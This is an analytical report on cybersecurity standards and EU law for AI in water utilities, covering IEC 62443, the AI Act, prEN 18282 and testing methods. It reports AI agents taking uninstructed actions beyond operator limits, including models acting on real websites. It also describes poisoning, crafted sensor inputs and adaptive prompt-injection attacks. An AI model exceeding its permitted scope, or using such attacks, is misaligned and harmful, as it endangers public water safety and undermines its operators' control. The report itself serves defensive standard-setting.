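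In October 2026, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, named this kind of event an "SI control incident" ("SI" stands for super intelligence). The agencies define it as significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise the limits its operator has set, whether stated or implied. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to act, so actions caused by a prompt injection or a deliberate backdoor count as instructed.

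NIST, NSA and CISA distinguish a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a system or its information is the target. An incident can be both, for example when an agent breaks into another company's computers without being told to. Control incidents can also happen outside computing. The agencies' examples include unauthorised payments and the unauthorised use of physical actuators, such as the valves and pumps of a waterworks. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* interprets the distinction as a question of whether the agent itself departed from its mandate.

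If a dosing agent lowers the permitted range, it can be hard to tell whether a hidden instruction or the agent's own plan was responsible, because the controller's log looks the same either way. An investigator needs a record of everything the agent read beforehand, which IEC 62443 doesn't require.

In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

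The agencies wrote their ten voluntary practices mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, and note that the practices may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that this leaves the victims exposed. For example, a waterworks cannot supervise somebody else's agent that interferes with its website or controller, so it has to rely on its own defences, for which IEC 62443 is still the best guide.

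### Treating the agent as an untrusted insider

Parnes, who co-founded a security company, wants organisations to govern agents as identities, much as they govern staff accounts. On this view, a standard does not need to explain why an agent misbehaves. The waterworks would give the agent its own account and as few permissions as possible, keep a complete log, and assume that the agent might do anything its permissions allow. NIST similarly argues that secure agents will depend on established identity practices.

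These rules already exist, so a company can write them into a contract now. They also work whether an agent has been hijacked or simply goes beyond its task, because a firewall that lets only one number into the dosing zone stops both.

The comparison with staff is imperfect, though. Employers screen new staff, and employees know they can lose their jobs or go to prison, but an agent has no comparable deterrent. Agents also work much faster than people. According to NIST, even an agent with strictly limited permissions may gain more by exploiting vulnerabilities or finding forgotten credentials. The company therefore has to secure every old password in the plant, as well as the agent's own account.

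Asking a person for approval, the usual remedy for doubtful cases, becomes less effective the more often it is used. If the agent asked the operator for permission 60 times a shift and one request in 1,000 was dangerous, the operator would see a dangerous request about once in 17 shifts, after approving roughly a thousand harmless ones. NIST calls the result consent fatigue and compares it to attacks that bombard people with login prompts until they tap "approve". The waterworks would do better to require approval only for a few serious actions, such as changing the permitted range, and to block most of the others.

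The largest gap is that permissions limit what an agent can access but don't ensure that it uses that access well. An agent allowed to set any dose from 0.8 to 3 milligrams per litre can choose 0.8 on the day of a storm. A human insider with the same permission could do the same, but the company has trained that person and can ask why.

### Writing requirements for behaviour

A standard could instead regulate the agent's conduct directly, for example by requiring it to stay within the task its operator set. Drafters could start from the definition from NIST, NSA and CISA. Their term for a near-miss, an event that could foreseeably have become an incident, would help owners notice problems early.

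Such a requirement is difficult to check. ISO and IEC rules don't allow subjective requirements, and "the agent shall respect the implied limits of its task" is highly subjective. Testing helps only partly. Suppose the company accepts that the agent exceeds its authority in one task out of 10,000. At 200 tasks a day, that would happen about once every 50 days. By the same calculation as for the leak detector, demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 test tasks without a violation, and the supplier would have to repeat them whenever it changed the model. The tests would also have to resemble the situations the agent later meets, which nobody can list in advance for an agent that plans its own steps.

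Some requirements on conduct are easier to check because they concern the system around the agent. A standard could include three that an assessor can test in an afternoon. The supplier would have to state the agent's permitted actions in a form that a separate program can enforce. The operator would have to be able to stop the agent within a fixed number of seconds while dosing continues. The log would have to contain everything the agent read before each action.

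These requirements complement the insider approach, which a company should adopt first because it is available now. The requirements would fit into a profile of IEC 62443 without waiting for a new part, and WG 31's work on quality indicators could then supply what the profile lacks. Legat's plan for the series includes levels of autonomy. A standard could tie permissions to these levels, so that an agent that only recommends a dose faces fewer requirements than one that sets it. TC 65 would have to combine WG 31's expertise in agents with WG 10's expertise in security. It has already done something similar for AI and functional safety through a joint group with SC 42.

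## What does European law require, and which standards would meet it?

A water company can write limits on its dosing agent into a contract, but the supplier may refuse to sign. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that sorts AI systems by risk, makes some security measures a legal duty. The Act sets out what a supplier must achieve and leaves most of the technical detail to standards, nearly all of which the European committees have yet to finish.

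### Article 15(5) and the presumption of conformity

Article 15(5) of the AI Act sets cybersecurity requirements only for "high-risk" systems. These systems must withstand attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting their vulnerabilities. The technical solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, they must include measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks (such as extraction) and model flaws.

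The article contains no numbers, so it doesn't specify how many false records a dosing model must tolerate. Nor does it specify a test for this. A supplier can choose its own threshold and test and justify them to the authorities, or it can follow a harmonised standard.

Harmonised standards begin with the European Commission, which publishes its priorities in an annual work programme and then develops requests to the standards organisations, according to CEN and CENELEC's training slides *From policy to practice* (2026). The three organisations are CENELEC for electrical technology, ETSI for telecommunications and CEN for most other fields. Their committees draft the standard and vote on it, and the Commission can then cite it in the EU's Official Journal. Once it is cited, a company that follows the standard has a "presumption of conformity". Help Net Security's *17 draft Cyber Resilience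 Act standards are open for comment* (2026) explains that a regulator then treats the product as meeting the law unless someone shows otherwise.

The presumption matters most when something goes wrong. If someone poisons the dosing model and the supplier followed a cited standard, the authorities investigating have to show why that wasn't enough. A supplier that used its own method has to show that the method was adequate. The presumption covers only the legal requirements that the standard addresses, which are listed in an annex to each standard.

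### The dates after the Digital Omnibus

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the supporting standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated on 21 October 2026.

The EU responded by moving the dates. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gives the late standards as one of its reasons. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the duties would have applied. The new dates depend on why a system is high-risk:

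- **2 December 2027** for systems that are high-risk because of their use. Annex III of the AI Act lists these uses, which include safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as toys and medical devices. Annex I lists those laws.

Most of the models in the waterworks would therefore face the earlier date, if they count as safety components. The Omnibus defines a safety component as one that is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or whose failure endangers people or property. The model that detects chlorine leaks from microphone audio qualifies because it is meant to reduce a health risk. A model that predicts when to reorder chlorine probably doesn't qualify. The dosing model is a less clear case, because its supplier might sell it as a way to save chemicals, and the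 Omnibus excludes systems used solely for "performance optimisation" and similar purposes. But the exclusion does not apply if a failure would endanger health, so the dosing model probably qualifies. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the Commission published draft guidelines on this classification in May, two months before the definition changed.

Systems already on the market are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers a type and model, so a supplier that lawfully sells its first dosing controller in November 2027 can continue to sell identical ones for years without meeting Article 15. The amended article does not mention retraining, so a supplier and an authority could disagree about whether retraining the AI model every month is a significant change in design. Suppliers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in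 any case, and this deadline may cover systems for the many waterworks that towns run.

### What the draft standard prEN 18282 contains

The standard for Article 15(5) is still a draft, prEN 18282, "Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems". Working Group 5 of JTC 21, the joint CEN and CENELEC committee on AI, wrote it. DIN, Germany's standards body, dates the start of the project to November 2024. A year later, the group previewed its text for the committee's leadership and the Commission, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce. DIN and its counterparts in other countries put the draft out for comment in May 2026.

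The draft applies to high-risk systems over their whole life cycle, and suppliers of other AI systems can use it too. It leads the supplier (the "provider" in the Act's terms) through a chain of steps. For the dosing model, they might go like this:

1. **Circumstances.** The supplier describes what the model is for, where it runs and which assets need protection, such as the weights and five years of logged readings. A binding annex covers assets specific to AI.
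2. **Vulnerabilities.** The model trains on files that a dozen employees can edit.
3. **Threats.** One of them, or someone with a stolen login, could add false records.
4. **Risks.** The supplier judges how likely and how harmful this would be, and whether it can accept the risk.
5. **Measures.** If it can't, it chooses measures, tests them and documents the result.

The draft requires the supplier to link vulnerabilities, threats and measures, so an assessor could ask which threat a particular filter is meant to counter. The method resembles the risk assessment in IEC 62443 Part 3-2, but none of the draft's headings mentions graded security levels. The results feed into the general risk management system that the AI Act requires, so the draft does not set up a separate one. CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft standard for that general system, went out for comment in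 the same month.

The clause on measures is a grid. It takes the five problems in Article 15(5) and sets out the same five responses for each, which makes 25 combinations. Here is one row of the grid, data poisoning, with examples for the waterworks:

| Response | Aim | Against false records in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Stop the attack from succeeding | Only two engineers can add to the training files |
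| Detect | Notice an attack or an attempt | Someone compares each month's records with laboratory samples |
| Respond | Act once somebody notices | The plant returns to the hand-written dosing rule |
| Resolve | Remove the cause | The supplier deletes the false records and retrains the model |
| Control | Limit the consequences over time | The controller keeps the dose within a narrow range |

The last response is particularly useful, because it makes the supplier plan for attacks that the other four miss.

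The draft gives generative AI less space, with one subsection of about a page that isn't divided into the five responses. It does define direct and indirect prompt injection, but no heading mentions agents. For the dosing agent that reads its supplier's emails, the draft would add little to ordinary access control.

The draft leaves out conventional cybersecurity, meaning logins, firewalls, software updates and everything else that isn't specific to AI. These requirements "remain applicable", so a supplier needs at least one other standard for them. Some attacks can be missed by both standards, though the split is sensible on paper. In the attack described earlier, the attacker replaced the readings of a stormy day with those of a calm summer one. The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a small perturbation, but these readings are entirely different from the true ones. Its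 broader definition of model evasion may cover the case, but the tampering happened in the sensors, so a supplier could reasonably class it as conventional cybersecurity and leave it to the plant. IEC 62443 has no requirement on believable false readings, so neither standard might deal with them.

Under the draft, suppliers can also replace a measure that is "not reasonably attainable" with an alternative and justify the alternative in the technical documentation. This is because techniques for securing AI are more mature for some kinds of system than for others.

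### What followed the enquiry

DIN closed its comment period on 15 July 2026. CEN and CENELEC don't seem to have announced a result. On 21 October, the European Parliament's researchers listed all but one of the requested AI standards as still under development.

EN 18286, on quality management for AI suppliers, shows roughly how long a standard takes to go from the end of its comment period to citation in the Official Journal. Its comment period ended on 22 January 2026, according to the blogger adamleonsmith in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. The Commission announced the citation about nine months later, on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). At the same pace, prEN 18282 would be ready for citation around April 2027, leaving suppliers about seven months before the December deadline. This estimate may be optimistic,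 since the working group on quality management had agreed on its draft unanimously.

Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that EN 18286 gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17, which covers quality management. A supplier who follows the standard can show that its company is well organised, but not that its model resists poisoning, so the standard doesn't help with cybersecurity in the meantime.

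### The Cyber Resilience Act

A second EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, covers much of what prEN 18282 leaves out. It applies to "products with digital elements", which means most connected hardware and software, with or without AI. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* gives routers, microcontrollers, operating systems and connected door locks as examples. The law also covers remote data processing that a product needs for one of its functions, so the dosing model stays in scope even if it runs in the supplier's cloud. The law takes full effect in December 2027, within days of the AI Act's duties for the waterworks.

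The standards for this law are also late. The first, published on 18 November 2026, sets out general principles for the whole life of a product, and the Commission counts over 30 more in preparation. The draft of the first standard, CEN and CENELEC's *Cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements* (2025), excluded anything specific to one category of product. Other standards will cover the categories. ETSI has drafted 17 of them, whose final versions were due by December 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA* (2026). These 17 cover network equipment, security software and connected household devices, and contain little for makers of industrial controllers.

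For industrial controllers, the European committees want to use IEC 62443-4-2, which covers components. CENELEC's planned amendment, whose German project began in July 2026, would align the IEC requirements with those of the Cyber Resilience Act, so that CENELEC can offer the amended standard for citation. Other parts of the IEC 62443 series are going through the same process. Proell (2025), in *IEC/IEEE 60802 brainstorming*, argues that this makes it unnecessary to harmonise every industrial security standard separately, because those who write other standards can map their requirements to those in Part 4-2. A supplier could then use the map to see which requirements a network protocol already meets.

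The IEC's version of the amendment is due in August 2027, four months before the law takes full effect, and the citation would still have to follow. Suppliers who wait for the citation will have almost no time to change their products.

### From an IEC text to a European standard

IEC 62443, a worldwide series, reaches Europe through the Frankfurt Agreement, which the IEC and CENELEC signed in 2016. Under the agreement, the IEC normally develops a standard and CENELEC runs its own procedure in parallel, so European committees don't write a competing text. National committees vote on the same draft once in each organisation. If CENELEC approves it, IEC 62443-4-2 becomes EN IEC 62443-4-2, and CENELEC's members in all 34 countries have to adopt it unaltered as a national standard, which in Germany is DIN EN IEC 62443-4-2. These countries include Britain, Switzerland and Türkiye, where EU laws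 do not apply.

The agreement makes an IEC text a European standard, but does not give it a presumption of conformity. The IEC writes for water companies in Canada and India as well as in Europe, and doesn't arrange its clauses to match an EU law, so Part 4-2 needs a European amendment before the Commission can cite it.

CEN has a similar arrangement with ISO, called the Vienna Agreement. JTC 21 has adopted some international AI texts, and CENELEC (2026) lists EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026, the European edition of the international standard on AI management systems, among its new publications. But for Article 15(5), the committee wrote its own text instead of adopting ISO/IEC 27090.

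### One controller under three laws

Suppose a German company sells two versions of an industrial controller that contains a trained model. One sets the chlorine dose in a waterworks. The other monitors the machine that presses water out of the sludge, and stops it when the controller's camera recognises a worker's hand.

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to both versions, because each is a connected product. The other two laws divide between them:

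| Law | Dosing version | Press version | Applies from | Standards that would help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Yes | Yes | December 2027 | General principles standard; amended EN IEC 62443-4-2 |
| AI Act | Yes, if it is a safety component in the water supply | Only a few articles, mainly on classification | 2 December 2027 for the dosing version | prEN 18282 for cybersecurity, prEN 18228 for risk management, EN 18286 for quality management |
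| Machinery Regulation | Probably not, since the controller isn't part of a machine | Yes | 20 January 2027; requirements for high-risk AI by 2 August 2028 | Machinery standards; the AI Act's standards for the AI part |

For the dosing version, the company has to meet Article 15(5) of the AI Act. Under Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, a high-risk AI system that meets that law's cybersecurity requirements also counts as meeting the AI Act's. The Omnibus copied this rule into Article 42 of the AI Act to make it easier to find.

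Conformity with the Cyber Resilience Act satisfies Article 15(5) only in so far as the company's EU declaration of conformity covers the requirements of Article 15. Building the controller to the amended Part 4-2 would leave most of Article 15(5) uncovered, because that standard contains nothing specific on training data or crafted inputs. The safer reading is that the company can cover both laws in one declaration, using Part 4-2 for logins and updates and prEN 18282 for the model. If authorities accepted Part 4-2 alone, manufacturers could avoid the AI-specific duty for every connected product.

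If the company bought the model from someone else, Article 25 of the amended AI Act requires a written agreement between the two on the information and technical access the company needs to comply. This gives a small controller maker some leverage over a much larger AI developer. The rule exempts free and open-source components other than general-purpose AI models. So if the company downloads an open-source anomaly detector, it has to investigate possible poisoning without help from the publisher.

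The water company has fewer duties, unless it trains its own dosing model and puts it into service under its own name. In that case it becomes a provider, with the same duties as the controller company.

Until July, a model like the one in the press version would have come under the full high-risk rules of the AI Act as well as the Machinery Regulation. The Omnibus moved machinery to a different section of Annex I, whose products are subject to only a few articles of the AI Act. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, through delegated acts that apply by 2 August 2028. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from the French occupational risk body EUROGIP, concludes that manufacturers should in principle no longer need a separate assessment under each law, but that the real effect depends on what the delegated acts contain. *What the Omnibus changed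 outside the AI Act* says the protection was moved rather than dropped.

That is the plan, but it is not yet law. The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, so for up to 18 months the press will have to meet its general safety requirements but not the requirements for high-risk AI. EUROGIP notes that no harmonised machinery standards deal with AI yet. In the meantime, a manufacturer may use the AI Act's harmonised standards to obtain a presumption of conformity with the Machinery Regulation for the AI part. Once the Commission cites prEN 18282, the company could therefore use it for a product that Article 15(5) does not directly cover.

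The shortcut through the Cyber Resilience Act (Article 42) and the duty to sign an agreement with a model supplier (Article 25) apply in the dosing case but not to the press. Neither article is among those that still apply to machinery or those that the delegated acts must reflect. The company will therefore have to negotiate access to the model's documentation without the law's support.

It is also unclear whether the press model is high-risk. Under Article 6, AI in a product is high-risk only if the product needs an assessment by an outside body. The Machinery Regulation requires such an assessment for safety components with "self-evolving" behaviour based on machine learning. A model that stops learning before it leaves the factory may or may not fit that description.

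### Late, vague and divergent?

The standards are well behind schedule, and CEN and CENELEC have responded by shortening the procedure. In October 2025 they asked JTC 21 to form a small expert group to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also decided to let the committee publish a standard without the usual final vote if the enquiry on the draft goes well, and deal with any comments in the next version. They describe this as an exceptional and temporary measure, and point out that the enquiry remains open to everyone.

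Some of the committee's experts objected, according to the November 2025 newsletter. Postponing the comments seems a more serious problem than losing the final vote, because by the time of that vote countries can usually do little except accept or reject a finished text. If a trade union or a water company pointed out in June 2026 that prEN 18282 has almost nothing on agents, the first edition could appear unchanged and still give a presumption of conformity. The December issue of ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) describes a calendar that strictly limits the time for resolving comments.

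Outsiders also struggle to follow the work, because the committee's projects are confidential while experts are drafting them. Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudswoman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry into this in 2025. She has asked the Commission for more openness about how the standards organisations work, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (27 November 2026). Her request comes late for prEN 18282, whose enquiry has closed, but it could affect the second edition.

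According to its scope, prEN 18282 provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure is adequate. The draft also aims for an "appropriate" level of security and allows alternatives that the supplier can justify, which leaves a lot to judgment. Two suppliers could document very different protections for the same dosing model and both claim to follow the standard.

Part of the vagueness comes from the law, because Article 15(5) asks for measures "where appropriate". Fixed thresholds would also become outdated quickly, as estimates of how much poisoned data an attacker needs already have. A documented justification at least gives an authority something to examine and reject. The draft's clause on testing will largely determine how objective the criteria are in practice.

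A supplier who sells worldwide may have to deal with ISO/IEC 27090, prEN 18282 and ETSI's EN 304 223, which cover the same attacks but differ in scope and detail. According to Help Net Security, the ETSI standard covers systems based on deep neural networks. A dosing model made of simple decision trees would fall outside it but could still count as an AI system under the AI Act. The European draft, prEN 18282, takes its definition of data poisoning from a draft of ISO/IEC 27090 but extends it to data that the system uses while it is running.

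Adopting ISO/IEC 27090 would not have solved the problem, because it is guidance, and an authority can't check compliance with guidance. The AI Act also protects the health, safety and rights of people outside the organisation that owns the system, who get little attention in ISO/IEC 27090. JTC 21 does use international texts where they fit, for example on logging, where ISO leads the work.

An AI developer that already follows ISO/IEC 42001 still has the extra work of meeting EN 18286 if it wants the presumption of conformity for quality management. The Omnibus addresses a related problem, the overlap between EU laws, by requiring the Commission to request standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and the product laws together. For the controller company, one such standard could cover the press version under both the AI rules and the Machinery Regulation, but the committees would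 first have to finish the standards it builds on.

### The United States and China

Neither country has a close equivalent of the EU's presumption of conformity for AI. In the United States, federal agencies must apply NIST's SP 800-53 controls to their own systems, and a 1995 law requires them, where practical, to use voluntary industry standards instead of writing their own. NIST's AI documents are voluntary for private companies. A supplier that follows IEC 62443 because a contract requires it gains no legal presumption in its favour.

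China's national standards are either mandatory by law or recommended, and it promotes them abroad. China's market regulator announced on 24 November that the EU had adopted an international standard on data quality for AI whose development China had led, according to *ЕС възприе китайски стандарт за качеството на данните при изкуствения интелект* in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. The regulator expects the standard to be an important technical basis for assessing compliance with European rules. That may be premature, because a European standard does not bring a presumption of conformity until the Commission cites it. China has also translated 15 of its national AI standards into languages including English and Lao, and plans to adapt 78 more for use abroad. A country that writes the international text early can shape European practice without a vote in CEN or CENELEC, because their committees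 often start from what ISO and the IEC have already published.

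## How is compliance tested, and what does a certificate prove?

Following a standard helps a supplier with customers and authorities only if somebody has checked that the supplier follows it. The check can be done by the supplier itself (a first-party assessment), the customer (second-party), or an independent body (third-party). IEC TS 62443-6-1, the specification for evaluating service providers, can be used for all three. Usually only a third-party assessment leads to a certificate.

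The AI Act prescribes an internal check for AI used as a safety component in the water supply, such as the dosing model. The supplier tests the model, compiles the documentation and signs the declaration of conformity, and no outside body has to review any of it. Outside assessment is compulsory mainly for certain biometric systems and for AI in products that already need it under other laws. Organisations known as notified bodies carry out this work. BSI, which sells such assessments, points out that the AI Act requires notified bodies to examine datasets, bias and logs, which their existing approvals don't fully cover.

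### Who certifies what

A water company that wants more than the supplier's own assurance can ask for a certificate. Two international schemes certify against IEC 62443. IECEE, the IEC's system for testing and certifying electrical equipment, works through national certification bodies and laboratories that recognise one another's results. In ISASecure, the programme of the ISA Security Compliance Institute, independent certification bodies also carry out the assessments.

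| What the body assesses | Standard | IECEE | ISASecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A supplier's development process | IEC 62443-4-1 | Yes | Yes |
| A component, such as a controller | IEC 62443-4-2 | Yes | Yes |
| A complete control system | IEC 62443-3-3 | Yes | Yes |
| An integrator or maintenance firm | IEC 62443-2-4 | Yes | No |
| An organisation's management of AI | ISO/IEC 42001 | No | No |

The IEC doesn't certify anyone itself. According to a notice in its publications, independent bodies do the certifying and the IEC takes no responsibility for their services. The first four rows don't cover the waterworks' day-to-day operation, although ISASecure has also developed an assessment for operating sites. A controller's certificate can be correct even if the controller sits behind a badly configured firewall.

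Certification bodies offer certificates for ISO/IEC 42001 separately. The standard, published in December 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages the AI it develops or uses. An auditor checks whether the organisation has a policy, has made people responsible for it, assesses the risks and effects of its AI systems, and corrects what goes wrong. The organisation chooses controls from an annex and must justify leaving any out. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit every year.

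This shows the water company that its supplier has a process for considering poisoned data, but not how the dosing model behaves when somebody poisons the data, because the auditor doesn't attack the model. An IEC 62443-4-1 certificate has the same limit because it covers how a supplier works, not any one product. ISO/IEC 27090 contains only guidance, so suppliers can't be certified against it. A supplier that advertises itself as "27090 certified" has either misunderstood the document or is trying to mislead its customers.

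### An evaluation under Part 6-2

IEC TS 62443-6-2, published in January 2025, describes how to judge a component against the technical requirements of Part 4-2. The aim is that different evaluators get the same result. Suppose a certification body uses it to evaluate the dosing controller, which now has the trained model built in, and the supplier has asked for security level 3.

The evaluation can start only if the supplier already develops its products according to Part 4-1. The evidence has to come from processes at maturity level 3 or 4, so written policies are not enough without records showing that the supplier follows them. The supplier also has to state whether the controller meets each applicable requirement alone or only with help from the surrounding system.

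In the first step, the evaluator reads the description of where the controller will run, the threat model, and the list of requirements the supplier has selected, and judges whether they fit together. If the supplier assumed a locked cabinet, for example, the threat model can leave out somebody plugging in a laptop, but the instructions to the buyer have to mention the cabinet. In the second step the evaluator goes through the evidence:

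- the design documents, including those for bought-in and open-source parts;
- the security guidelines for the buyer;
- the tests for each requirement, meaning whether a test exists, what it found, and whether the tests together cover everything;
- the reports on wider security testing, such as penetration tests, in which specialists try to break in. The evaluator considers how independent the testers were and how serious the remaining vulnerabilities are.

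The evaluator then writes a report with an overall assessment. Much of the work is reading the supplier's own tests, and Part 6-2 doesn't prescribe specific tools for finding vulnerabilities. A skilled penetration tester and a mediocre one could therefore write similar-looking reports on the same controller, even if the skilled one found many more vulnerabilities.

Part 6-2 distinguishes two ways of reaching a verdict, using definitions from the evaluation method for the Common Criteria. To "check" is to use simple comparison, and to "examine" is to use analysis that draws on the evaluator's expertise. Testing whether the controller rejects an unsigned update is close to a check, and two evaluators will nearly always agree on the result. Judging whether the threat model is complete requires an examination. An evaluator who knows machine learning might ask what happens if somebody falsifies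 the training records, a question other evaluators might never think of. Part 4-2 has no requirement on how well the model copes with false records.

A certified product may also need additional equipment to reach its stated security level. The controller in the earlier example lacked a second factor at login, and the water company solved the problem with a gateway. Part 6-2 allows an evaluator to accept that kind of solution. The supplier marks the requirement as "met by system integration" and documents what the buyer has to add. A buyer that reads only "level 3" on the certificate may not realise that it still has to buy a gateway to get part of that protection. Buyers should ask for the list of requirements with the supplier's answer for each one.

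Part 6-2 explicitly doesn't define a certification scheme, so each scheme makes its own rules about what happens after a software update. A certificate normally applies to the version the evaluator saw. If every patch cancelled it, suppliers would have a reason to delay patches, which would make plants less secure. To avoid this, the supplier usually analyses what a change affects and repeats the relevant tests, and the certification body decides how much to look at again. The requirement for a Part 4-1 process gives the buyer some reason to believe that the supplier tested the patch.

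### More weight for the evaluation methods

IEC TS 62443-6-1, the evaluation document for service providers, pairs criteria with examples of acceptable evidence. TC 65 is turning this Technical Specification into a full standard, and Serbia approved a project in February to adopt the new text, according to ISS's *Security for automation and control systems* (2026).

For components, Europe is going further than the IEC has so far. The draft European amendment to IEC 62443-4-2 adds a binding annex with an evaluation method of over 30 pages. Another, non-binding annex has about 25 pages on grades of security test and on modules that testers can combine. The draft also defines an "authenticated security test", in which the supplier gives the tester a login. Such tests can find vulnerabilities that a tester without a login would miss, so it helps a buyer to know which kind the evaluator relied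 on.

### The testing clause of prEN 18282

Clause 11 of prEN 18282 is the closest thing to Part 6-2 for attacks specific to AI. In the draft that DIN and its counterparts published for comment, it takes up about four pages, compared with about twelve for the protective measures. The clause opens with general requirements and an overview of the types of test. The table lists the clause's other subjects, with invented examples for the dosing model.

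| Subclause | Subject | Example for the dosing model |
|---|---|---|
| 11.2 | Life cycle triggers | Test before the first release, after retraining, and when the works changes its water source |
| 11.4 | Poisoning resistance | Train a copy on data with known false records and compare the doses |
| 11.5 | Adversarial testing | Craft sensor readings that make the model recommend too little chlorine |
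| 11.6 | Confidentiality | Try to work out whether a particular day's readings were in the training data |
| 11.7 | Model or algorithm exploitation | Look for readings at which the dose suddenly jumps |
| 11.8 | Composite and red-team testing | Combine false training records with false readings, or hire people to act as attackers |
| 11.9 | Acceptance criteria | Decide which results are good enough |

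A test result describes the system on the day of the test, so a standard has to specify which events require a new test. HITRUST, an American organisation that certifies information security, requires companies to test AI systems for threats such as poisoning before deploying a new model, before deploying new or significantly modified infrastructure, and at least once a year. The rule leaves unclear whether a retrained model counts as new, so a company that retrains a dosing model every month might test it twelve times a year or only once.

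**Poisoning.** Poisoning tests are expensive because the supplier has to train the model again on bad data. Someone also has to decide how much bad data to use. For example, five years of hourly readings come to about 43,800 records. One evaluator might add 438 false records, or 1%, the smallest share that Ozbek and colleagues tried on their anomaly detectors. Another might add 44, or 0.1%. A third, having read the work by Souly and colleagues on language models, might distrust percentages and choose a fixed number. The same model could pass one of these tests and fail another.

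ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security Testing of AI* (2024) describes techniques for testing a model with adversarial inputs. In metamorphic testing, the tester changes an input in a way whose effect is known. For example, if the raw water gets cloudier and nothing else changes, the recommended dose should not fall. In differential testing, the tester gives two models the same readings and investigates any disagreement. Gradient-based techniques need full knowledge of the model, because they use its weights to calculate which small change in the readings would move the dose the most.

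prEN 18282 has a separate subclause on what the attacker knows, and NIST's (2025) catalogue of attacks also classifies attackers by their goals, capabilities and knowledge. A tester who has the dosing model's weights can use gradient-based techniques and will nearly always find more than one who pretends to know nothing about the model and can only send readings and look at the answers. Suppliers have an incentive to assume an ignorant attacker, since their model will look better. For the waterworks, it seems safer to assume the attacker has the weights, because they could leak through the supplier's employees, a hack of the supplier or a stolen laptop.

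To test confidentiality, a tester can show the model 1,000 daily records, half of them from the training data, and try to tell from its answers which half each record belongs to. By guessing, the tester would get about 500 right. If the tester gets 800 right, the model reveals a lot about its training data. A waterworks may not worry much about that, but a hospital would have to take it seriously.

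### Would two evaluators reach the same verdict?

The test result depends largely on the acceptance criteria in prEN 18282. According to DIN's contents list, the criteria in the German edition begin on the same page as red-team testing and the first three subclauses on documentation. That leaves room for a few sentences of principle, but not for a threshold for each attack and each type of AI system.

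The supplier will probably set its own thresholds and defend them. Suppose two evaluators test the same model against the same criterion, that no crafted input should push the dose dangerously low, and that one attempt in 200 would do so. The first evaluator has a day and makes 20 attempts. The second has a larger budget and makes 500. If the attempts are independent, the first has a 90% chance of finding nothing and passing the model, and the second has an 8% chance. They would reach different verdicts about 84% of the time, without either making a mistake.

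To agree, the evaluators would need to share the criterion, the list of attacks, the limits on how far the attacker can alter the inputs, and the assumption about what the attacker knows, and to put in roughly the same amount of effort. Common Criteria laboratories already use a similar approach. They rate an attack by the time, expertise, equipment, access and knowledge of the product it requires, and a product passes at a given grade if it withstands attacks up to the corresponding rating. SC 27's work on extending the Common Criteria to AI could extend this approach to trained models, though nobody yet has much experience rating the effort a poisoning attack requires.

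There is a case for leaving thresholds out of prEN 18282, because it covers everything from dosing models to software that sorts job applications, and a number that suits one would be wrong for another. A European standard could still require the supplier to report the test in a fixed form, stating the number of attempts, the attacker's assumed knowledge and the best attack found. Two evaluators might still disagree, but a water company could see why. Belliardi lists tests and evaluations among the standards that manufacturers still lack, and suggests that the committees consider "canonical forms for testing".

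The committee may not have time for any of this in the first edition. The catalogue entry for the draft (DIN EN 18282 in Germany) lists a publication date of 12 January 2027.

### How much the result depends on the tester

AI research suggests that the strength of a test can decide the result almost on its own. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 published defences meant to protect language models against prompt injection and similar manipulation. Most of the original evaluations had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. New attacks adapted to each defence, using automated search, machine learning and human testers, succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

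The defences were the same in both rounds of tests. The original evaluations had mostly used fixed collections of known attacks, and a defence can be tuned to stop those without becoming much harder to attack in general. A certificate based on such a collection would have reported the test results accurately while giving a badly misleading picture of security.

The study concerns language models, so the 90% figure can't be applied precisely to a dosing model with four sensors. But the problem carries over. The anomaly detector that Chebolu and colleagues tested caught most random changes but often missed coordinated ones, so an evaluator who tried only random changes would have judged it effective.

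Adaptive testing takes skilled people and is hard to repeat exactly, which puts it in tension with Part 6-2's aim of repeatable results. A failure may also reflect an attacker far more capable than any who would target a small waterworks. One compromise would be a fixed set of tests that every supplier must pass, followed by a limited period in which specialists try whatever they like. The fixed tests would make suppliers comparable, and the open period would catch defences that work only against those tests.

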